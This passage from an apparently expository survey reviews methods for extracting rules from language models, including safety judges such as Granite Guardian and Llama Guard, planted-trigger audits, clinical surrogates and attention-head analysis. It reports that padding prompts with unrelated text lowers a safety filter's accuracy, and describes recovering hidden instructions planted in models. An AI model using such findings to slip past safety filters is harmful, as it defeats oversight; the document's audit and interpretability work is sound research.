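Rules about literal words also miss ideas that a text expresses in different words, such as "puffing away" for fast breathing. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on six yes-or-no tasks in *J-Miner*. For each task, they trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, as a classifier and fitted rules with 16 predicates to its answers. Rules about literal words agreed with the classifiers on 72% of texts on average, while rules of the same size agreed on 89% when their predicates came from the classifier's internal activity. Literal words were nearly enough for spotting spam in text messages, where the rules agreed with the classifier on 92% of texts. For toxic comments,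 agreement was 61%, hardly better than the 57% from always giving the classifier's more common answer.

Another option is to ask a language model whether a predicate holds, for example "does this note describe fast breathing?" In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), three experts and several models annotated 1,000 texts for features such as sentiment, metaphor and politically charged language. The best model, GPT-5-chat, had an F1 score of 0.80 against the experts' majority view. (F1 combines the share of a method's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Agreement among the experts was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so part of the difficulty comes from the predicates. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a grading guide with terms such as "legitimate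 viewpoints", which political traditions define differently. A model that applies the guide has to use one definition, and readers can't tell from the guide which one it used.

Newer models still have this problem. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many leading models on checking single criteria in research and coding tasks. It found substantial noise in their judgments, and the weaker models were very sensitive to the wording of the request. A majority vote over repeated checks helped, though each extra vote helped less. Small error rates add up when a rule has several predicates. If a model judges each predicate correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges every predicate in a three-predicate rule correctly only 73% of the time.

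A surrogate can also work without named predicates. The surrogates in *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) compare each sentence of a text with typical example sentences and add up the evidence. A hotel review might count as positive because one sentence resembles an example about cleanliness and another resembles one about service. Across four small language models and four datasets, these surrogates gave the same answer as the model on about 90% of texts. A reader can read the examples but can't check by hand whether a sentence matches one, because a neural network computes the resemblance.

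### From single verdicts to "if, despite" rules

Companies increasingly use language models to grade text, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Researchers call these models judges. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents two algorithms for extracting rules from judges. CLoVE explains single verdicts, and GloVE merges the explanations into a global rule set.

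In one of their examples, a judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE explains the verdict as follows.

1. A separate language model, the generator, proposes concepts that favour each possible verdict. For "harmful" these include "cutting off heads", and for "harmless" they include "culinary context".
2. LIME, a local explainer that deletes words and observes how the judge's answer changes, finds the influential words. Here "cut off" favours "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" favour "harmless".
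3. Another language model, the verifier, checks whether the influential words support each concept, and CLoVE drops concepts without support.
4. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful *because* of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

Many judges can output only a label, so a separate model generates the concepts. These concepts are therefore guesses about the judge, and only LIME tests the judge's behaviour. Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that the concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but the verifier only compares concepts with words. The words "cut off" would support "violence", "use of knives" or "instructions for causing injury" equally well, and the check does not show which of these, if any, affected the judge's decision.

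GloVE then turns many such explanations into a few rules. It builds a network with one node per concept and an arrow from each "because" concept to every "despite" concept in the same explanation. In each round, it groups similar concepts that support the same verdict, and a language model suggests labels for each group. A tool called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each label. GloVE keeps the label that the most concepts imply with probability above a threshold $t$, and replaces those concepts with that label. After the last round, each remaining concept $u$ with arrows to $v_1, \dots, v_L$ gives a rule of the form "verdict if $u$, despite $v_1, \dots, v_L$".

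These rules are easy to misread. "Harmful if violence, despite culinary context or video game" sounds as if the context made no difference. When GloVE predicts a verdict, however, the rule applies only if violence is present together with at least one of the listed contexts:

$$u \wedge (v_1 \vee \dots \vee v_L) \;\rightarrow\; \text{harmful}.$$

A plain request for help with a stabbing, with no such context, does not match the rule. Only a concept without any arrows gets a rule of its own. The network can also produce the rule "harmless if culinary context, despite violence", which matches some of the same texts. The paper's main text gives neither a tie-break for texts that match more than one rule nor a default for texts that match none. Decision sets have the same gaps.

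### What the two lemmas prove

Gajcin and colleagues call the result "provably faithful" and state two lemmas about the merging. According to Lemma 4.1, there is a homomorphism from the original network to the final one, so if an arrow linked two concepts in the original, an arrow in the same direction links the concepts that replaced them. Merging therefore loses no links, though it can add some.

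Suppose the judge called one prompt harmful because of "cutting off heads" despite "culinary context", and another because of "stabbing" despite "video game". If the two violent concepts merge into "violence", the new rule also covers beheadings in a video game, which the judge may consider harmless. If all the concepts for "harmful" were merged into one node and all the concepts for "harmless" into another, the lemma would still hold, but the rules would be useless.

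Lemma 4.2 concerns how probable a merged concept is. It states that after $N$ rounds its probability exceeds $t^N$ times the summed probabilities of the original concepts. As printed, this cannot hold in general. If two concepts each have a probability of 0.8 and $t$ is 0.9, then after one round the bound is $0.9 \times 1.6 = 1.44$, and no probability exceeds 1. The sum is valid for merged concepts that never occur together, but concepts such as "violence" and "weapons" often do. A safe version uses only the most probable of the merged concepts, $c_{\max}$:

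$$P(\text{label}) \ge t^N\, P(c_{\max}).$$

With $t = 0.9$ and 20 rounds, $t^N$ is only 0.12.

The bound also limits errors in only one direction. "Stabbing" implies "violence", but it also implies "potentially upsetting content". A vague label passes the test most easily, and the test does not stop it from covering texts that the judge would treat differently. Both lemmas connect the final rules only to the local explanations. No proof connects those explanations to the judge, so the case for faithfulness depends on experiments.

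### Agreement with two safety filters

Gajcin and colleagues extracted rules from two judges that companies use as safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, on seven collections of test prompts. They compared their method with GELPE. The table shows the fidelity of each method's rules.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
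|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The highest figures are the least informative, as the F1 scores in the same paper show. If the rules and the filter agree on a share $a$ of the prompts, F1 for the label "harmful" can be at most $2a/(1+a)$. It reaches that maximum only if there is no prompt that both call harmless. For Llama Guard, GloVE's F1 scores on AgentHarm, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, which match the maximum up to rounding. A single rule that calls everything harmful would produce the same pattern. (For Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests, the reported F1 of 0.99 is higher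 than an agreement of 0.95 allows, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or use another definition.)

The other four datasets are a better test. GloVE's average fidelity on them is 0.78 for Granite Guardian, against 0.63 for GELPE. For Llama Guard the averages are almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.66, but on three of the four datasets GELPE's F1 scores are only 0.16, 0.28 and 0.08, while GloVE's are between 0.66 and 0.70. GELPE got much of its agreement with Llama Guard by calling prompts harmless. GloVE's concepts therefore seem much better than GELPE's words at identifying the prompts that Llama Guard flags, though they still mispredict about a third of its verdicts.

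The results also vary between runs. The full GloVE method's fidelity for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was first reported as 0.83, but it was 0.74 when Gajcin and colleagues compared it with a version without FactReasoner. Without FactReasoner, fidelity for Granite Guardian fell to 0.05 on AgentHarm and 0.0 on SimpleSafetyTests. For Llama Guard on OpenAIMod, fidelity rose from 0.56 to 0.73, but F1 fell to 0.0, so the rules never correctly predicted a "harmful" verdict.

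### Rules that hold steady when the judge does not

Gajcin and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 100 prompts from each of five datasets by adding unrelated text at the start and end, elaborating on the content, or substituting synonyms. They then measured how much accuracy fell for the judge and for the rules. Adding unrelated text to the OpenAIMod prompts lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 0.29 and raised the rules' accuracy by 0.04. Gajcin and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules are more robust.

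For an explanation, it is a failure. If Granite Guardian starts to miss harmful prompts when they are surrounded by other text, a faithful description of Granite Guardian should miss them too. One can calculate the minimum disagreement from the accuracies. Whenever one of two classifiers is right about a text and the other is wrong, they disagree about it. So for a judge $M$ and rules $R$ on the same texts,

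$$\text{share of disagreements} \;\ge\; \big|\,\text{accuracy}(M) - \text{accuracy}(R)\,\big|.$$

On the full, unaltered OpenAIMod dataset, the judge was 0.01 more accurate than the rules. Suppose the same was true of the 100 sampled prompts, with the judge correct on about 80 and the rules on about 79. On the altered prompts, the judge would be correct on about 51 and the rules on about 83, so they would give different verdicts on at least 32 prompts, and fidelity would fall from 0.83 to at most 0.68. If the judge had instead started 0.17 ahead, the most that a fidelity of 0.83 allows, the two would still disagree on at least 16% of the altered prompts.

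The same happened with the other rewrites of these prompts. Elaboration lowered the judge's accuracy by 0.26 and the rules' accuracy by 0.07, and synonyms lowered them by 0.24 and 0.07. A small difference in accuracy does not show that the rules still matched the judge, because the calculation gives only the minimum disagreement between them. On BeaverTails, added text lowered both accuracies by 0.02, but the rules had already disagreed with the judge on 29% of the original prompts. Measuring fidelity on the rewritten prompts would have shown directly how often the rules matched the judge.

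(For XSTest, every reported change in accuracy is exactly zero, for both judges and all seven kinds of alteration. That looks like a fault in the scoring.)

The rules may have stayed accurate because GloVE uses a language model to find the concepts, and the added text may not have confused that model. In the earlier notation, $q$ was more reliable than the judge. A company that wants a better filter might want such rules, but they would mislead someone trying to learn when the existing filter fails.

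Gao and colleagues show how much agreement depends on $q$ in a cleaner experiment. They kept their 16 predicates and the rules fixed, but replaced the predicate readings from inside the classifier with predictions from a separate small network that received only the text. Average agreement with the classifiers rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When training also rewarded this network for matching the classifier's output, agreement reached 93.3%. Yet the network got all 16 predicates right for only 17% of texts and got about four wrong on average. Its readings mostly moved the rule's score towards the classifier's output, so the errors improved agreement. For sarcasm detection, agreement rose from 75% to 89%, although F1 for the predicates was only 0.36.

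A language model that checks for "violent intent" might introduce the same error if it tends to answer yes whenever a text seems harmful overall. The rules would then match the judge well, but their stated conditions would have little to do with the result.

Agreement on a classifier's mistakes is a better test of a surrogate than average agreement, because two good classifiers agree on most texts just by being right. Gao and colleagues collected 281 texts that their classifiers had mislabelled. The original rules, which used readings from inside the classifiers, matched 66% of these mistakes, and rules about literal words matched 51%. When they refitted the original rules to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' answers, average agreement stayed at 89% and agreement on the mistakes fell only to 64%, so the original rules had captured little that was specific to the classifiers'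 errors.

### Looking for rules that someone planted

Nobody knows the true rules behind an ordinary language model's answers, if there are any, so it is hard to check whether an extracted rule has the right condition. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, avoids this problem by planting known rules and then trying to recover them. The test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2023 and 2024.

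1. Each model listed thousands of topics about climate, health and gender equality, between 4,179 and 10,544 after the removal of near-duplicates.
2. The same model scored every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive, controversial or interdisciplinary it is.
3. The model then explained each topic. If the topic's scores met a planted condition, the software added an instruction about how to write the explanation.
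4. Software measured the length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity of the explanation, and the unmodified model graded it for three kinds of misleading presentation.
5. A rule learner tried to predict these measurements from the 11 scores.

There were three sets of instructions. The simplest required one sentence if the topic scored 4 or less for commonness, and several paragraphs otherwise. The second required several paragraphs if commonness was at most 2 and positivity at least 3. It also required a negative, subjective tone if positivity was at least 4. The third added convoluted language if the interdisciplinarity score was 1, 3 or 5. There were 14 planted triggers per model, with each measurement that an instruction should affect counted separately.

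Sovrano's own learner, RuleSHAP, builds on an older method called RuleFit. RuleFit grows many small decision trees, treats their paths as candidate rules, and runs a regression that gives most of the candidates a weight of zero. RuleSHAP first uses SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, to find out which of the 11 scores matter most. SHAP normally changes an input and runs the model again, but nobody can edit a topic to make it slightly less common. RuleSHAP uses the most similar existing topic instead. The trees then test important scores more often, and the regression penalises rules about them less:

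$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert v - Xw \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j + \epsilon}.$$

Here $v$ holds the measurements, $X$ records which rules match which topics, $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$, and $\rho_j$ is the average importance of the scores in that rule. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall penalty, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The rule with the largest weight ranks first.

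The strictest measure, MRR@1, is the share of planted triggers for which the top-ranked rule is an exact match. It averaged 0.571 for RuleSHAP, 0.314 for RuleFit and zero for ordinary decision trees. With 14 triggers in each of five models, these averages correspond to 40, 22 and 0 of the 70 triggers.

| Planted condition | RuleSHAP | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Two scores combined | 18 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
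| Set with separate ranges | 12 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| All | 40 of 70 | 22 of 70 |

The last kind of condition is difficult because each path through a tree can select only an unbroken range of a score, so no single rule can state "1, 3 or 5". Some of the 12 matches are for simpler conditions carried over from the second set of instructions to the third. For GPT-4o, for example, the top rule for length under the third set was that uncommon, positive topics get longer explanations. This rule is correct but leaves out interdisciplinarity.

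Sovrano also checked whether the top rule picked out the right topics, even if it stated a different condition. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the median score was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. RuleFit therefore identified the affected topics about as well as RuleSHAP, but it named the exact condition little more than half as often. This is experimental support for the concern that surrogates can predict well for the wrong reason, as when a rule about urea stands in for one about creatinine. Neither method produced a set of rules short enough to read in full. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, and an auditor who doesn't know the planted rule has only the ranking as a guide.

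The test was also easier than a real audit because Sovrano wrote the triggers in terms of the same 11 scores that the learner received. The software used the same stored numbers to decide when to add an instruction, so $q$ was perfect for the planted conditions. If the trigger had been "the topic names a country", none of the 11 scores would have measured it, and the learner might have returned a rule about geographic variability that agreed fairly well but was wrong. Sovrano acknowledges that someone must define the relevant properties in advance. The scores also depend somewhat on wording. In a check on 80 topics, rephrased requests gave the same score 87.5% of the time, and a difference of one point can decide whether a trigger applies.

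In models without planted instructions, RuleSHAP found patterns such as easier language for common topics and harder language for controversial ones. For the smaller Llama model, the leading rules' effects had the same direction on new topics 97% of the time on average. One rule selected 173 dense, uncommon and negative topics that tended to get subjective explanations. When Sovrano added an instruction to write objectively for those topics, measured subjectivity fell from 0.53 to 0.15. The rule can therefore help target an instruction. But an instruction to be objective would probably reduce subjectivity for other topics too, so the drop isn't much evidence that the rule describes why the explanations were subjective. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" and testing them with targeted changes to the input.

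### Clinical decisions

Medical researchers can avoid much of the trouble with predicates by writing the text themselves. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 simulated patients from a list of clinical variables, turned each record into sentences and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a prediction. The researchers already knew every value, so they didn't need a model to extract the predicates from the text. They fitted regression formulas instead of rules, but one could fit a decision set to the same answers.

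In one experiment, language models estimated kidney function from age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or White). An earlier clinical formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment medical societies have since abandoned. In the surrogates, the multiplier was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4's multiplier would raise a Black patient's estimate from 55 to about 63, above the usual cut-off of 60 for chronic kidney disease, which might delay treatment.

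This is stronger evidence than the linear model that journalists fitted to COMPAS scores, where race could stand in for other inputs. Han and colleagues drew each variable separately, so race did not correlate with creatinine or age among the simulated patients, and the race multiplier could not come from those inputs. However, this method makes some simulated patients unrealistic, especially when there are many inputs. In a heart disease experiment with 20 risk factors, the surrogate for Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted slightly lower risk as uric acid rose, contrary to established medical knowledge.

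Han and colleagues then tested the heart disease surrogates on the records of 357,113 people in Britain, and all three predicted heart attacks and strokes slightly better than a standard risk score. They take this as support for the explanations, but it tests how accurate the surrogates are about patients, not how faithful they are to the language model. In the kidney experiment, the models' direct answers clustered around certain values, while the surrogates gave smooth estimates. This makes the surrogates more useful for prediction, but they don't reproduce the clustering. Han and colleagues warn that finding no bias with this method does not prove that there is none, since the researcher may have left out the variable that matters.

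A variable that affects a model's answer may come from the request rather than the patient's record. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen and Llama models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman had a high or low risk of diabetes. The eight values in each record stayed the same, but the request varied. Some versions stated how much worse it was to miss a future case than to raise a false alarm, using 11 ratios and three phrasings.

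A sensible decision-maker should say "high" more readily as missed cases become more serious, and less readily as false alarms do. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing did this. In many others, a larger number in the sentence shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it described. Even a sentence stating that both errors were equally serious changed the balance of errors in every model.

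A decision set over the eight patient values would leave all of this out. If a hospital fitted one under a single version of the request and found that it agreed perfectly with the model's answers, the rules could still become wrong if someone reworded the request, even with the same patients and model. Researchers could add the cost ratio as another input and vary it in the simulated requests, as Liu and colleagues did. But the phrasing mattered too, and nobody can list in advance all the ways of phrasing a request.

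## Rules from a network's internals and from the model's own account

A rule fitted to a language model's answers can predict them well and still include a condition the model didn't use, because many rules fit the same answers. Researchers who have the network's weights can look for rules in the computation itself, and anyone can ask a model for its reasons. Neither would add much for a decision set, since its printed rules are already the computation.

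### Attention and learned features

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. It updates these lists layer by layer. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, parts called attention heads move information between tokens. A head compares the current token $t$ with itself and each earlier token $i$, gives every comparison a score $s_{t,i}$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

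$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,i})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(s_{t,j})}.$$

The head then passes on an average of the information at those tokens, weighted by $a_{t,i}$. Because the weights add up to 1, more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

The individual numbers in these lists rarely mean anything, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few "features" chosen from thousands. A feature is inactive for most tokens and often activates for a recognisable reason, such as the end of a web address. Researchers usually look for that reason by reading the texts that activate the feature most. This method is subjective, and it can reveal only what those texts contain, not what must be absent for the feature to activate.

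### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for explicit rules instead. They take one feature in a head's output and ask which input features switch it on. Two numbers computed from the weights matter here. The attention score measures how strongly a token with feature $q$ attends to a token with feature $k$, and the value score measures how much $k$ then raises or lowers the output feature. They describe three kinds of rule:

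- A skip-gram rule raises the output feature when $k$ occurs somewhere before $q$. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule lowers it. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on which of two things occurs more often.

Counting rules can arise when the other two kinds compete for attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "speaks" gives each "Montreal" twice the weight of each "Vancouver", that a Vancouver contributes $+1$ and a Montreal $-1$, and that no other token matters. With $v$ mentions of Vancouver and $m$ of Montreal, the output is

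$$\frac{v - 2m}{v + 2m}.$$

One mention each of Vancouver and Montreal gives $-1/3$, so the feature stays off. Three mentions of Vancouver and one of Montreal give $1/5$, so it switches on. The same two rules match both texts, so any fixed tie-break between them would give both texts the same result. To reproduce the difference, a decision set would need predicates about the number of mentions.

Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads:

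1. Describe the input to each head with 24,576 features from an existing autoencoder, and train a new autoencoder on each head's output.
2. For one output feature, take the 100 input features with the highest value scores. For each of these, take the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. This leaves 10,000 pairs out of about 600 million.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying their two scores or by estimating from sample texts how much each pair affects the output feature.
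4. Predict that the output feature is active if at least one of the top pairs occurs in the text.

The result is in effect a decision set in which every rule has the label "active" and the default is "inactive". Friedman and colleagues tested it on 100 features per head, using the texts that activated each feature most and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it. They found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. One first-layer feature needed little more than "If" followed by "then". Another needed many pairs, such as "vehicle" with "sober" and "truck" with "seat", but is still easy to understand because the pairs all concern cars. Features in later layers generally needed more rules, and the rules described them less well.

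This test favors the rules, as Friedman and colleagues partly acknowledge, because a random inactive text seldom resembles an active one. Suppose the rules catch 90% of active cases and wrongly fire on 5% of inactive ones. With equal numbers of each, 95% of their positive predictions are right. If the feature is active at only 1% of positions in ordinary text, just 15% are right. The full set of rules would also be very large. Each head's autoencoder has 2,048 output features, so 100 rules per feature would make about 29 million rules for the attention heads alone.

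Absence rules are harder to notice. One feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The most activating texts don't reveal this because "twitter" is missing from them. The lactate condition hidden in the third rule of a rule list poses a similar problem, though a reader can recover it from the list. To check such effects, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts, and the average activation fell further with each copy. They report in one part of the paper that over a fourth of first-layer features have an absence rule, and in another part that over a third do. They also report that such rules become more common in higher layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor.

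This method does not work for some features. An attention head may attend by position, for example always to the previous token, and pass on something that depends on meaning, such as whether that token is an adjective. The search assumes that the same input feature matters for both, so it can miss these cases. Beyond the first layer, the conditions refer to other features instead of words, and those features need explanations too. Even a perfect rule would explain only one number inside the network, and many further steps lie between that number and the model's answer.

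### Replacing attention heads with programs

A rule about an internal part of a model can be tested by replacing the part with the rule and checking whether the model still works. Rules fitted to the model's answers don't allow this test. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used short Python programs as the rules for attention heads. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of where each head attended in simple children's stories, and had it write a program that would produce the same pattern from the text. The work covered 1,664 heads across four models and cost about $150.

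They scored each program by its overlap with the head's real attention pattern, where 100% means identical. The best program for each head averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. But for over 95% of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, the best program was written for a different head. Many heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, so one program can fit many of them.

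Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by as little as 16% on average. But in TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. For GPT-2, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results on question-answering tests until about half the heads were gone. The early replacements are therefore weak evidence that the programs are right, since a head that hardly matters can be replaced by almost anything harmless.

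The programs did better than deletion once the replacements reached more important heads, and in GPT-2 and Llama they kept perplexity lower than deletion did at every level tested. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first tenth of heads replaced. So the programs capture part of what the heads do, but they describe only where each head attends and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

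### When a tree can be recovered from a network

Is there any case in which someone can recover the whole model as rules, with a proof? Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gives one. Distillation here means turning a model into a simpler one that rarely disagrees with it. The difference from fitting an ordinary surrogate is that the algorithm may look inside the original model. The theorem has these conditions:

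- Every input is a yes-or-no value, and the network computes exactly the same function as some decision tree.
- For every path that starts at the top of that tree, including paths that stop partway, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 if all the conditions on the path hold and 0 otherwise. The weights must not be too large.

For the three-rule model written as a tree, the second condition would require that a single weighted sum of the activations show whether "lactate below 4 and breathing rate at least 25" is true. Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis, and many experiments support it for other kinds of features.

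The algorithm grows combinations of predicates as Apriori does, but it keeps those that the network encodes instead of those that are common. It first tests whether a probe, a small linear model, can predict each predicate from the activations. It extends those that pass by one more predicate, tests again, and repeats this up to the depth of the tree. Then it assembles the surviving combinations into the tree that agrees with the network most often. The search stays manageable because, as Boix-Adserà proves, activations of limited size can encode only a limited number of such combinations with small weights.

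The resulting tree disagrees with the network on less than any chosen share of cases, with any chosen probability below 1. The running time is polynomial in most of the quantities involved, but it grows exponentially with the depth of the tree unless all combinations of inputs are equally likely. The same task is NP-hard without looking at the activations.

Boix-Adserà tested the method on random trees with 100 possible inputs, training a network on examples from each tree and then trying to recover the tree. At depths two to four, the largest searches recovered all 15 trees perfectly. At depth five, four of the five recovered trees were right on all inputs, to two decimal places, and the fifth was right on 97%. That search used about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of the possible ones. A much smaller search, keeping only ten combinations at each level, got between 69% and 81% of inputs right.

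These networks learned from a tree. If a network computes something that no small tree can express, the theorem's guarantee does not apply, but the algorithm would still return a tree. The only warning would be a low agreement score, with the usual weaknesses of such scores. The theorem also requires named yes-or-no inputs, which a nurse's note does not provide.

### From transformers to short programs

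A program can express things that a small tree cannot, such as counting. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier tokens and averaging over them. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) prove in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a GPT-2-style transformer can be rewritten as an exactly equivalent program in a version of this language if a step that rescales its numbers can be made linear.

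An exact program can be too long to be of much use to a reader. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text, the exact program has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore delete every part whose removal hardly changes the output and, where they can, replace what remains with simple standard operations. This reduced the program to three lines, which count the characters and choose the most frequent. But they accept a shortened program if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs, so making the program readable also means losing the proof that it is equivalent to the network.

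Huang and colleagues found short programs only in networks that still worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on. They trained small networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The networks that worked on the longer inputs yielded short programs for all eight of their algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model amounts to a simple program, though parts of one might. *Weights to Code*, another paper from 2026, extracts programs from a purpose-built "Discrete Transformer".

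How a network got its weights also affects whether rules can be read from them. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), advanced language models wrote the weights of game-playing networks directly, without training them. The model Astra set only 4% of the weights in its network for the game Breakout, whereas ordinary training sets nearly all of them. Two AI agents then had to translate that network back into Python from the weights alone, without running it. The translation by GPT-5.6 Sol matched the network in every game state. A network by another model, Opus 5.5, could be translated exactly into rules only for board positions that can occur in a real game. These results show that rules can be read from weights, but these weights had been written to carry out a program, and a trained language model's weights may not contain one.

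### Asking a model for its rule

Asking a model for its rules takes far less effort than analyzing its internals, and it works on models whose weights are secret. Researchers can test the answer only when they know the true rule. Planted triggers provide known rules for testing rule learners such as RuleSHAP, and a similar approach works for testing a model's description of itself.

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, showed models five-word strings labelled by a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and had them label new strings. Some of the new strings had a word misspelled, moved or translated, to check that the model was following the intended rule and not a similar one. The models then had to state the rule in their own words. On the three rules each model followed best, Curie stated the rule correctly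 1% of the time, GPT-3 7% and GPT-4 72%. Given two statements of the rule to choose from, GPT-4 always chose correctly, while the smaller models did no better than chance.

Sherburn and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further until it followed ten of the rules more than 90% of the time, even on awkward strings. It stated none of them correctly in 200 attempts. Training on correct explanations barely helped, and the model still never correctly stated seven of the ten rules. So a model can reliably follow a rule it cannot state, whereas printing a decision set shows the rules it follows.

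Sherburn and colleagues finished most of this work by June 2023, and GPT-4's results were already much better than GPT-3's. But a correct statement of the rule doesn't prove that a model knows how it produced its own labels, because the labelled examples were in the prompt and the model could have worked out the rule from them, as a person could. They also note that a model that appears to follow "contains 'lizard'" might actually follow "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and no one would notice until the made-up word appeared.

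### Stated reasons for medical answers

Outside such puzzles nobody knows the true rule, but researchers can still check whether the facts a model cites are those that affect its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares two numbers for each fact in a question. The causal effect measures how far the model's answers shift when someone edits or removes the fact. The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that cite the fact as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two over all the facts in the question, so a score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects.

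The study used 30 medical licensing questions, each about an imaginary patient, and 30 questions designed to provoke social bias. GPT-4o wrote the edited versions, and each model answered every version of each question 50 times. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Medical questions | Social bias questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) |
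| GPT-4o | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models means little. All the estimates are positive, so the stated reasons carry some information.

One medical question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, is alert on arrival, insists she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Claude's answers depended most on her mental status on arrival, with an effect of 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. The sentence describing her as alert also describes her as anorexic, so a careless edit could have exaggerated the effect of mental status. Matton and colleagues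 acknowledge that the edits sometimes contain errors and that the method can fail when facts are related.

A score of 0.30 is hard to judge by itself, because even an exact explanation can score well below 1. The three-rule model, with R2 ranked above R3, shows how. For the 30-year-old with a breathing rate of 14, a saturation of 97 and a lactate of 1, only lactate can change the label by itself, so it gets an effect of 1 and the other inputs get 0. The explanation "R3 matched" cites age and breathing rate, so its correlation with the effects is $-0.58$. The correct reason, breathing rate with lactate, scores only $+0.58$, because breathing rate matters here only in combination with another input. A reader can work out why an explanation of a decision set scores low, but with Claude can only observe the low score.

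Explanations can also score high while omitting an important influence. One of the social bias questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is "generally incompetent". GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on it because its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which did affect its answers. The men's wealth had nearly as large an effect (0.28, against 0.37 for what they were doing), but only 2% of the explanations cited it. On the medical questions, the GPT models' explanations seldom mentioned demographic details, but those details also had little effect on the answers, so omitting them was faithful.

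### Written reasoning

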